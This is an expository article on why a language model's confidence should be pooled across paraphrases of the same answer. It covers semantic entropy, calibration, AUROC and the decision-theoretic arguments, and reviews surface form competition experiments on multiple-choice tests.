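# Semantic equivalence of generated answers: why a language model's uncertainty must be pooled across paraphrases

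## Strings, meanings and what a confidence score is for

"15 pages", "fifteen pages" and "It is 15 pages long" all give the same answer to the question "How long is the report?", but a language model assigns a separate probability to each wording. This matters for a confidence score, a number that should be high when an answer is probably right and low when it is probably wrong. If the score comes from the probability of one wording, a model that would answer fifteen pages almost every time can still get a low score, just because the answer can be worded in several ways. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer before measuring confidence avoids this problem.

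### How a model assigns probability to an answer

Language models produce text in tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a token as a piece of a word, often three or four characters long, though very common sequences and important words such as numbers usually get a token of their own. At each step the model calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next, given the question and everything written so far. These are conditional probabilities: "pages" is likely after "15" when the question was about length, and unlikely after "Dear". Multiplying them along the string gives the sequence probability, the probability of the string as a whole:

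$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s$ is the string, $s_i$ is its $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The rows below show invented probabilities for the three answers. The last factor in each row is the probability that the text stops there.

| String | Conditional probabilities | Sequence probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "15 pages" | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
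| "fifteen pages" | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.16 |
| "It is 15 pages long" | 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.13 |

The most probable string gets 0.36, which looks like a model that is more likely wrong than right. The three together get 0.65. (A bare "15" would add a little more.)

Longer strings also tend to get lower probabilities, however certain the model is of the answer. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number no larger than 1, so sequence probability shrinks roughly exponentially with length. Many scores therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is about 0.71 for both "15 pages" and "It is 15 pages long". Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) remark in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this length normalisation has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification. The normalised scores are also no longer probabilities. These two alone add up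 to more than 1, which is why Farquhar and colleagues rescale their totals before using them.

The program usually writes an answer by sampling. It draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats. A second run with a different random seed may give a different string. In the invented example, about 36 runs in 100 would end in "15 pages". The share of samples that give a string therefore estimates that string's probability, without requiring access to the model's internal numbers.

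Temperature controls how randomly the model draws each token. The model first computes a raw score $z$ for each token and divides it by the temperature $\tau$. The softmax function, written $\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)$, then turns the scaled scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. A low temperature therefore gives nearly the same text every time, and a high one gives more varied text. The effect is only statistical, and NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a guide for the university's programmers, advises running a prompt repeatedly to get a representative sample.

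An uncertainty estimate from samples thus depends on the sampling temperature. On trivia questions, Kuhn and colleagues found that raising the temperature made the sampled answers more diverse but less often correct, and that their uncertainty scores worked best at an intermediate value, 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1 to measure uncertainty, and generated a single answer at 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt.

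Users of current commercial models often do not have these choices. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token log-probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none", which GPT-6 Astra does not support. A probability-based score for GPT-6 Astra therefore has to come from asking the same question several times, at the temperature OpenAI has chosen, and counting the answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default.

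### When two strings are one answer

Most machine-learning programs have mutually exclusive outputs. An image in class 17 is not also in class 29, as Kuhn and colleagues put it, so the largest class probability can serve directly as a confidence score. The same is true of multiple-choice questions, where one token (A, B, C or D) carries the whole response. But in free text, an output usually means the same as many other possible outputs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may name the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", where it is unclear how to derive a meaningful confidence score from token probabilities.

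A string is the exact sequence of characters or tokens that a model outputs. Two strings are semantically equivalent if they give the same answer to the question. A meaning class is the set of all strings that give one particular answer. Pooling means adding the probabilities, or the sample counts, of all the strings in a meaning class.

Semantic equivalence should be an equivalence relation: every string is equivalent to itself, if A is equivalent to B then B is equivalent to A, and if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Any relation with these properties sorts every string into exactly one meaning class, so the classes exclude one another, as image classes do, and their probabilities sum to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues make this explicit with a "collapsing function", which maps each string to its class and so turns the language model into an ordinary classifier. Real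 answers do not always satisfy the third property. "15 pages" might pass as the same answer as "about 15 pages", and "about 15 pages" as the same as "14 pages", but "15 pages" and "14 pages" are different answers. In practice, another program usually decides which answers count as equivalent.

Two answers should count as the same when their meanings match, even if their words or grammatical form differ. Linguists distinguish these three kinds of sameness. A model that produces "Fado is the national music of Portugal" twice has repeated the same words. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" have the same grammatical form but contradict each other, while "The capital of France is Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" differ in form but mean the same. Answers with identical words also have the same form and meaning, but answers can share a form or a meaning without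 having identical words. A score based on how similar the text looks can therefore separate answers that mean the same or group answers that don't. "15 pages" and "fifteen pages" mean the same but share only one word. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D, which is wrong but differs by only one letter.

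The definition of semantic equivalence includes the question because a short answer often has no complete meaning without it. "Paris" alone is just a name, so it can't be true or false. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". "15" means fifteen pages in reply to "How long is the report?" and fifteen people in reply to "How many people signed it?"

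Answers that look interchangeable can also differ in meaning depending on the question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford group behind the paper of the same name, gives the example of a question about what encephalitis is an inflammation of. The system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", although they are different answers to that question.

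### What people do with the score

A confidence score is useful if it changes what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues list declining to answer, warning the user and looking the matter up as the main options when an answer is doubtful. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a threshold rule in which the system returns its most probable answer if the confidence $c(x)$ is at least $\tau_c$, and otherwise abstains, verifies or defers to someone else. With a threshold of 0.5 and the invented numbers from above, the system refuses if it takes its confidence from the best single string (0.36) but answers if it uses the pooled probability (0.65).

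The right threshold depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and a refusal scores 0, answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right is above 0.8. The penalty might be much larger in medicine.

Some models already behave as if they applied such a rule. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability of the chosen option. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, not to answer. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the other explanations they tested. They also altered the internal activity of one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. Pushing it toward high confidence made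 the model abstain less often, and pushing it toward low confidence made it abstain more often. Because the questions were multiple-choice, paraphrase could not distort the confidence score.

Failing to pool uncertainty across paraphrases can distort the score when a system decides whether to search. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) describes a system that drafts an answer from the model alone and runs a search only if the draft's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The uncertainty is informative, because the accuracy of answers given without a search fell steadily as the threshold rose and more doubtful questions were included. But it is calculated from the token probabilities of a single draft, without pooling, so a model whose probability is divided among several wordings of one correct answer could trigger an unnecessary search.

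Systems that use a model's uncertainty to decide when to search are popular because they save money. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared uncertainty scores with more elaborate ways of making that decision. The scores did better on questions that need one fact and about equally well on questions that chain several, and they required fewer than one search per question on average. But they fell well short of an ideal score that would always detect when the model already knew the answer.

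The list of uses has grown since then. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use uncertainty to choose between asking the user a clarifying question, calling a tool and spending more computation on reasoning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score on the final answer comes too late for agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, because an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it.

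### Entropy, calibration and AUROC

Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over the possible outcomes. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed: $H = -\sum p \log p$. It is zero if one outcome has all the probability and highest if all outcomes are equally likely. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, and the entropy is 0.94 (using natural logarithms). If "Rome" is replaced with "It's Paris", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, because the three probabilities have not changed. Pooling "Paris" and "It's Paris" gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy over meaning classes, called semantic entropy, is 0.33.

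Entropy and pooled probability are both computed without checking whether an answer is true. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) defines confidence over meaning classes, so paraphrases get the same confidence by definition. Samples show how often a model produces an answer, but treating that frequency as the model's degree of belief requires a further assumption, which the paper calls sampling faithfulness. Most work of this kind makes this assumption without stating it. Even if the frequency does match the model's belief, that belief can be wrong, so researchers check the scores against correct answers.

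Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its rate of correct answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.8 each. If eight are right, it is calibrated on those answers, and if six are right, it is overconfident by 0.2. To measure calibration over a whole test, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose six of the ten answers were right, and the model gave ten more with a confidence of 0.5, of which five were right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.1.

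AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and chance gives 0.5. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A system that answered only when the score was above 0.75 would raise its accuracy on these questions from 60% to 100%, but it would withhold one correct answer.

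A score can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Matta and colleagues describe a score that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. It is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate good answers from bad, so its AUROC is 0.5. Dividing all five scores in the last example by ten ruins the calibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.83. Good ranking is enough for someone who can tune a threshold on questions with known answers. The 0.8 rule derived from costs above also needs calibration, because it treats the score as the probability that the answer is correct.

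For free text, Kuhn and colleagues preferred AUROC. They argued that checking calibration would require the total probability of every possible way to say the correct answer, which they considered intractable. Nakkiran and colleagues later did measure calibration, by sampling many answers to each question, grouping them by meaning, and taking the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence.

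## The mathematical case for adding up probability over paraphrases

Suppose someone asks a model "How long is the report?" and the model can reply with four strings. It writes "20 pages" with probability 0.34, "15 pages" with 0.30, "fifteen pages" with 0.22 and "It is 15 pages long" with 0.14. The most probable string is "20 pages", but the other three all give the answer 15, and their probabilities add up to 0.66, so the model is about twice as likely to answer 15 as 20.

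Wording can therefore change which answer a system returns, as well as how confident it looks. Many systems use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Here each of the four strings begins with a different token, and "20" is the most probable. Greedy decoding returns "20 pages", even though the model would give that answer in only about a third of random samples.

### The probability of a meaning

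The probability of a meaning class $c$, given the question $x$, is the sum of the probabilities of its strings:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

This follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Each run of the model produces exactly one string, so the strings are mutually exclusive, and the probability of getting any one of several strings is the sum of their probabilities. The event "the model answers 15" occurs when the output is any of the three strings above. In Kuhn and colleagues' formal terms, pooling keeps the model's distribution but considers only a smaller collection of events, those about meaning. Semantic confidence is the probability of the most probable class, here 0.66.

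The formula assumes that every string has exactly one meaning. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) builds this into its definitions, where the prompt and the string together determine the meaning. But a string can be ambiguous. "15", in reply to the question about length, might mean fifteen pages or fifteen minutes of reading. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, give a more general formula, which divides a string's probability among its possible meanings:

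$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s} p(c \mid s, x)\, p(s \mid x)$$

If "15" had a probability of 0.10 and meant pages nine times out of ten, it would contribute 0.09 to fifteen pages and 0.01 to fifteen minutes. The paper then assumes, as Kuhn and colleagues do, that each string has one meaning, so $p(c \mid s, x)$ is either 1 or 0 and the formula reduces to the simple sum.

The classes also have to cover everything the model might write. Some applications fix a list of possible meanings in advance, and the model may produce text that matches none of them. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) assigns the probability of such text to a separate category, "unexpressed mass". If a system recognises only page counts, and the model replies "I can't see the report" one time in five, the page counts have a total probability of 0.8. Rescaling their probabilities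 to add up to 1 would hide how often the model gave no page count.

### Separating uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about wording

Entropy over strings, or string entropy, also goes by the names naive entropy and predictive entropy. Semantic entropy applies the same formula to the pooled probabilities:

$$H(C) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

In the pages example, the string entropy is 1.34 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the semantic entropy is 0.64 nats. The remaining 0.70 nats are uncertainty about wording. A short derivation shows that the string entropy is exactly the sum of the semantic entropy and this wording uncertainty.

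The probability of a string is the probability of its class times the string's share of that class: $p(s) = p(c)\,p(s \mid c)$, leaving out the question $x$ to keep the notation short. "15 pages", for example, has about 45% of the 0.66 that belongs to the answer 15. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the string entropy becomes

$$H(S) = -\sum_{c} \sum_{s \in c} p(c)\,p(s \mid c)\,\big[\ln p(c) + \ln p(s \mid c)\big]$$

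The shares within each class add up to 1, so the terms with $\ln p(c)$ reduce to the semantic entropy. The other terms are the entropy of the wordings within each class, averaged over the classes:

$$H(S) = H(C) + \sum_{c} p(c)\,H(S \mid C = c) = H(C) + H(S \mid C)$$

The last term, $H(S \mid C)$, is a conditional entropy. It measures the uncertainty about the string that remains once the meaning is known. If the answer is 20, only one wording is possible, so no uncertainty remains. If the answer is 15, the three wordings have shares of 0.45, 0.33 and 0.21, with an entropy of 1.054. Multiplying that by 0.66, the probability of the answer 15, gives 0.70.

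*A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (Baez, Fritz and Leinster, 2011) derives the same quantity one outcome at a time. Each string $s$ contributes $p(s) \ln \frac{p(c)}{p(s)}$, where $c$ is its class.

| String | Probability | Probability of its class | Contribution to wording uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "20 pages" | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| "15 pages" | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
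| "fifteen pages" | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| "It is 15 pages long" | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.22 |

No contribution can be negative, because a class is at least as probable as any string in it. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) uses this fact to prove that merging outcomes never raises entropy. The entropy stays the same only if each class contains at most one string that the model could produce.

Baez and colleagues also point out that when outcomes merge in several stages, the losses at each stage add up, so we can calculate how much a missed paraphrase adds to the uncertainty score. Suppose the equivalence judge, the program that decides which answers mean the same, matches "15 pages" with "fifteen pages" but fails to match either with "It is 15 pages long". The score is then 0.98 nats, which still includes 0.34 nats of uncertainty about wording.

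Up to a constant factor, entropy is the only measure of uncertainty that satisfies the decomposition above and meets three other conditions. The measure must not depend on how the outcomes are labelled, must change continuously with the probabilities, and must be zero when only one outcome is possible. Baez and colleagues restate this theorem, which is due to Faddeev.

A common complaint about token probabilities, made in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), is that they conflate uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording. The decomposition measures the two separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". A model that wrote each of these half the time would have a string entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it from wording.

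The split depends on each string having one meaning. If strings can be ambiguous, the identity is $H(S) + H(C \mid S) = H(C) + H(S \mid C)$, where the extra term $H(C \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about what a known string means. A model that always wrote "15" would have a string entropy of zero, but its semantic entropy would be above zero if "15" could mean either pages or minutes.

Semantic entropy also describes only one model. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues start from a broader measure of uncertainty, which compares the model with others that could have produced the same training data. It adds the model's semantic entropy to the average divergence between the model's distribution over meanings and those of the other models. Researchers usually leave out the divergence because it is very hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters. A model can therefore have low semantic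 entropy on a question that another, equally plausible model would answer differently.

### How wording can reverse a ranking

Wording can add more entropy to some questions than to others, because some answers have many more natural wordings. A date can appear as "1 October 1998", "October 1, 1998" or "1998-10-01", while the answer to a yes-or-no question is often just "yes". If wording added the same amount of entropy to every question, string entropy would rank questions as well as semantic entropy does, since subtracting a constant from every score changes neither the order nor the AUROC.

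Suppose a model always gives the same answer to one question, but in ten equally likely phrasings. Its string entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. On another question, the model gives two conflicting answers equally often, each with a single phrasing, so its string entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. By string entropy, the model is much more uncertain about the first question, although its answer to that question never changes. Semantic entropy reverses the order, because it is 0 for the first question and 0.69 for the second.

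A system that refused to answer whenever string entropy was above 1 would refuse the question on which the model is consistent and answer the one on which the model is split. The probability of the most probable string doesn't help either, because it is 0.1 for the first question and 0.5 for the second.

String entropy could still be a useful score if models varied their wording more when they did not know the answer. The wording term would then contain some information about correctness, which pooling would discard. This is mathematically possible, so experiments are needed to measure how much pooling helps in practice.

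### Why decisions depend on meaning

The formula for pooled probability works for any way of grouping strings. Nakkiran and colleagues allow an arbitrary grouping in their theory of calibration, which could include grouping answers by their first letter. The formula therefore doesn't justify grouping by meaning in particular. The best reason to do so seems to be how people use the answers. Kuhn and colleagues remark that in most decisions based on generated text, changing the wording makes no difference as long as the meaning stays the same.

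Wang and Holmes (2024) make this precise with Bayesian decision theory in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*. They treat the model's distribution as a belief about what the correct response is. Let $r(a, s)$ be the loss from giving answer $a$ when the correct response is $s$. The best answer minimizes the expected loss, and that minimum, the Bayes risk, measures the model's uncertainty for the task at hand. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) applies the same decision rule to choosing what text to generate.

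Now suppose the cost depends on the correct response only through its meaning. Then $r(a, s)$ is the same for every string in a class, and can be written $r(a, c)$. The expected cost is

$$\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\,r(a, s) = \sum_{c} r(a, c) \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,r(a, c)$$

The best answer depends only on the probability of each class, so knowing how a class divides its probability among wordings would not improve the choice.

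If a wrong page count has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, 15 is the better answer, because its expected loss is 0.34 in any wording, while the expected loss of answering 20 is 0.66. "20 pages" would be the best answer only if replying "15 pages" when the correct response was "fifteen pages" were as bad as getting the number wrong.

The most probable meaning is not always the best answer, though. Suppose the reader wants to know how many sheets of paper to load into a printer. Running out halfway through has a loss of 3, and loading five sheets too many has a loss of 1. Answering 15 has an expected loss of 0.34 × 3 = 1.02, and answering 20 has an expected loss of 0.66 × 1 = 0.66, so 20 is the better answer despite its lower probability. The calculation still needs only the pooled probabilities, but the semantic entropy alone, 0.64, is not enough because it doesn't show which answer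 has which probability.

Different scores correspond to different costs. Entropy is the Bayes risk when the system reports a whole probability distribution and pays the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct outcome. If the system names a single outcome and pays 1 for being wrong, the Bayes risk is 1 minus the largest probability. Either cost can apply to strings or to meanings, which gives four scores for the pages example:

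| Cost | Outcomes are strings | Outcomes are meanings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative logarithm | 1.34 (string entropy) | 0.64 (semantic entropy) |
| 1 for a wrong choice | 0.66 | 0.34 |

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue for the score in the lower left corner, the probability of the most probable string. They show that it is as well founded in the theory of scoring rules as entropy is. That is correct, but the theory takes the set of outcomes as given, so it cannot justify treating "15 pages" and "fifteen pages" as separate outcomes. They also derive the corresponding score for meanings, and concede that their own score does not explicitly account for semantics. Their case against pooling is mainly practical, since one greedily decoded answer gives a good approximation to the probability of the most probable string, while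 finding the most probable meaning takes many samples.

Every expected cost in this argument comes from the model's own probabilities, so the argument needs good calibration, just as the 0.8 threshold did.

### When the wording matters

The decision argument fails if two strings with the same meaning can have different consequences. For example, "Should I liken you to a day in summer?" means roughly the same as "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", but only the second is the first line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18. A model that was asked for that line and produced each wording half the time would have a semantic entropy of zero but would misquote the line half the time. In a contract, replacing the defined term "the Supplier" with "the seller" might start a dispute in court, though the same change might make no difference in conversation. For questions like these, each wording should be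 its own class, and string entropy is the right measure.

Wang and Holmes give the example of style transfer, in which the model has to rewrite a text in a different style without changing its meaning. All good outputs have the same meaning, and so do many bad ones, such as a copy of the original. Semantic entropy therefore cannot distinguish a model that reliably gets the style right from one that often misses it.

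A fixed answer format can cause failures when a system outputs its sampled strings directly. Suppose a program accepts only answers of the form "15 pages", with the number in digits. The strings "fifteen pages" and "It is 15 pages long" have a combined probability of 0.36 and will fail, but a semantic confidence of 0.66 doesn't reflect this risk. The system can avoid these failures by first choosing the answer 15 and then writing it in the required form. The wording of the other samples doesn't affect whether the program accepts the output, so pooling them is still correct.

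In all these cases, strings should be grouped by whatever affects the loss. For Sonnet 18 that is the exact text, and for the program it is the number together with the format. Wang and Holmes drop the classes altogether. Their method instead takes any measure of how well one response substitutes for another, such as the scores researchers use to grade machine translations.

### Groups that are too small or too large

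Grouping answers by meaning can still separate ones that the user would accept as the same. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which a model was asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched. Of the three sampled answers shown, two gave the date 1 October 1998 and the third gave only the year. The system put the full date and the year in different classes and treated the model as uncertain. Counting these samples gives class probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and a semantic entropy of 0.64. For someone who only wants the year, all three answers agree and the entropy should be zero.

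Semantic entropy is less informative for longer answers. Wang and Holmes describe a model that is certain of its answer but supports it with different facts each time. Few of the responses logically imply one another, so the semantic entropy is as high as if the model were completely uncertain. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) finds that the number of classes rises with response length, and that newer models tend to write longer responses. Once nearly every sample is in its own class, the entropy computed from counts is almost constant. Ten samples in ten classes always give an entropy of 2.30, whether they agree on the main point or contradict one another.

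Merging classes can only lower the entropy, so a lower entropy is not evidence of a better grouping. In the pages example, an over-generous judge might group "15 pages" with "20 pages" because both describe a report of moderate length. The semantic entropy would fall from 0.64 to zero and the semantic confidence would rise to 1, although a third of the answers contradict the rest. A judge that puts all the answers to each question in a single class gives every question a score of zero, which means an AUROC of 0.5. Choosing a grouping therefore requires human judgments of meaning or a check of the scores against correct answers.

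A judge that misses paraphrases causes needless refusals and searches. If it merges conflicting answers, the system will give answers that the model would often have contradicted on another try.

A judge can also be inconsistent, and then the score may depend on the order of the samples. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with the first member of every existing class and start a new class if none matches. Suppose the judge matches "about 15 pages" with both "15 pages" and "14 pages", but not those two with each other. If "15 pages" comes first, "about 15 pages" joins it and "14 pages" starts its own class, which gives an entropy of 0.64. If "about 15 pages" comes first, both others join it and the entropy is zero.

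One response to these problems is to let answers be partly equivalent. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, Kernel Language Entropy. The method links each pair of answers with a weight that depends on whether each implies the other, only one implies the other, or neither does. It then builds a matrix from these links and applies the entropy formula to the matrix's eigenvalues. If only answers in the same class have links, the result is ordinary semantic entropy.

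The BSkyB answers show the effect in a simplified version of the method. "1 October 1998" implies "1998", but "1998" does not imply "1 October 1998". The calculation uses a matrix with 1 for each pair of answers that imply each other and 0.5 for each pair in which only one implies the other, divided by the number of answers, 3. Its non-zero eigenvalues are 0.79 and 0.21, which give an entropy of 0.52. This lies between the 0.64 for separate classes and the zero for a single class. The value of 0.5 is a choice that depends on the use, and a historian who needs the exact day would want a lower value than a reader who only needs the year.

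## Experiments that keep the meaning and change the wording

The most direct experiments on wording rephrase an answer or a question, keep the meaning the same, and check whether the model's probabilities move.

### Right answers in rare wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known early experiments, which tested GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both models are long obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The experiments used a then-common multiple-choice format in which the model receives the question without the options, and a program picks the option with the highest sequence probability as a continuation.

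One multiple-choice question is what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model that can answer the question is more likely to write "Bathtub", which isn't an option. Probability that goes to "Bathtub" can't go to "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle" can score higher. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, in which different strings for the same idea compete for a fixed total of probability. Another question is which North American nation has the most people. GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but ranks "Canada" higher if the option reads "U.S. of A." instead.

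Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by its probability after a generic prompt for the task:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{p(a \mid \text{question})}{p(a \mid \text{generic prompt})}$$

For CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the generic prompt is "? the answer is:". Suppose "Puddle" has a probability of 0.01 after the question and 0.001 after the generic prompt, while "Whirlpool bath" has 0.002 and 0.00001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but dividing each answer's first probability by its second gives "Puddle" a score of 10 and "Whirlpool bath" a score of 200. "Whirlpool bath" scores higher because the question makes this rare phrase 200 times as likely as the generic prompt does.

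Pooling would correct the same mistake by adding the probabilities of "Bathtub", "A bathtub" and so on to the 0.002, provided the equivalence judge accepted a bathtub as the same answer. The division instead discounts each phrase for how common it is in general, so it needs neither a list of paraphrases nor a judge.

The two methods can also rank answers differently. Suppose "water" has a probability of 0.6 after some question and 0.03 after the generic prompt, "mercury" has 0.1 and 0.001, and neither has any paraphrases. Pooling ranks "water" first, but division ranks "mercury" first, with a score of 100 against 20 for "water". By Bayes' rule, dividing by an answer's general probability ranks the options by how probable the question is given the answer, which puts an answer that is right for many questions at a disadvantage.

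The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) on five of the tests. The middle column uses the length normalisation described earlier.

| Test | Plain probability | Length-normalised | After the division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
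| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Holtzman and colleagues offer plausible explanations for the two losses. HellaSwag's wrong endings come from GPT-2 and often sound strange even on their own, so an ending's general plausibility is a useful clue, and the division removes it. On ARC-Easy, the right answer is often a stock phrase, which the division penalises for being common.

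### A test with only one string to score

Holtzman and colleagues used COPA to test whether competition between paraphrases was the problem, since higher accuracy alone doesn't show that it was. In COPA, the model chooses between two causes or two effects. One item begins "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". They reversed the item to compare the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Both options are now scored on the same string, so no paraphrase can take probability from one option but not the other.

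The reversal made the bar example much less sensitive to wording. In the original format, changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30 AM" lowered the log probability from about −16 to −20, which makes the probability about 55 times smaller if the logarithms are natural. In the reversed format, the log probability was about −12 for either time.

The accuracy results are less convincing. All the scoring methods do equally well on the reversed test, as the paper notes, but this is bound to happen because the scored string has the same length and general frequency for both options. Comparing plain probability on the original and reversed tests is more informative. Of the eight models, four did better on the reversed test, one did the same and three did worse. The largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, well below the 89.2% that the division achieved on the original test. Reversed sentences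 may be less natural, which could hide some benefit, but the results don't establish that competition caused most of the errors.

### Measuring the competition

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, set out to measure the competition itself. For each listed option $\ell$, they take the probability of its whole meaning class $c_\ell$ and subtract the probability of the listed string. The sum of these differences is the amount of competition:

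$$\sum_{\ell} \big[\,p(c_\ell \mid x) - p(\ell \mid x)\,\big] \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\ell} p(\ell \mid x)$$

The left side is hard to calculate because nobody has a complete list of paraphrases. The right side, which is easy to calculate, is all the probability outside the listed strings, and the competing paraphrases can't have more than that.

This also shows that competition could not have changed the model's choice when the probability left over from the top two options is smaller than the gap between them. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other answers. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", pooling would raise "puddle" to only 0.45.

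Showing the model the answer options can reduce the probability left for strings outside them. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on six models and three tests, either listing the options as text or giving each a letter and scoring only the letters. With lettered options and two worked examples in the prompt, competition between wordings could have changed at most 5% of the choices made by models trained to follow instructions.

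If competition had been the main cause of errors, removing it should have raised accuracy. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, with one worked example in the prompt:

| Model | Question only: probability on options | Question only: accuracy | Lettered options: probability on options | Lettered options: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT 30B | 2% | 57% | 97% | 18% |
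| GPT-3 davinci | 5% | 63% | 98% | 48% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 10% | 69% | 99.5% | 87% |
| text-davinci-003 | 14% | 71% | 99.9% | 79% |

OPT 30B and davinci, which had no instruction training, got worse when nearly all their probability moved to the options. The two instruction-trained models improved, although FLAN-T5 had seen CommonsenseQA in training. OPT 30B scored just 35% even with the options listed as text, so the letters don't fully explain its poor performance.

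These results don't prove that competition between wordings was harmless, because showing the options changes the task as well as the competition, and a model that can't use a list will do badly however its probability is divided. They do show that the share of probability on the listed strings is a poor guide to accuracy. In a separate comparison on MMLU, a broad exam test, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing the options mainly moved probability onto them, while showing the question mainly changed which option was most probable.

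The original explanation is therefore only partly supported. Competition does occur, and the "U.S. of A." example shows that it can change an answer. But better accuracy after the division is not evidence of how common competition is, because there is no general reason for the division to pick the same option as pooling. The upper bound doesn't establish how common it is in the question-only format either, because nearly all the probability there lies outside the options, and much of it may belong to unrelated text instead of paraphrases.

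The division also stopped being useful as models changed. It usually raised accuracy when the prompt contained only the question, but it lowered FLAN-T5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 87% to 68% when the prompt included lettered options. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend using the division and leaving out the options for models without instruction training, and using lettered options without the division for instruction-trained models.

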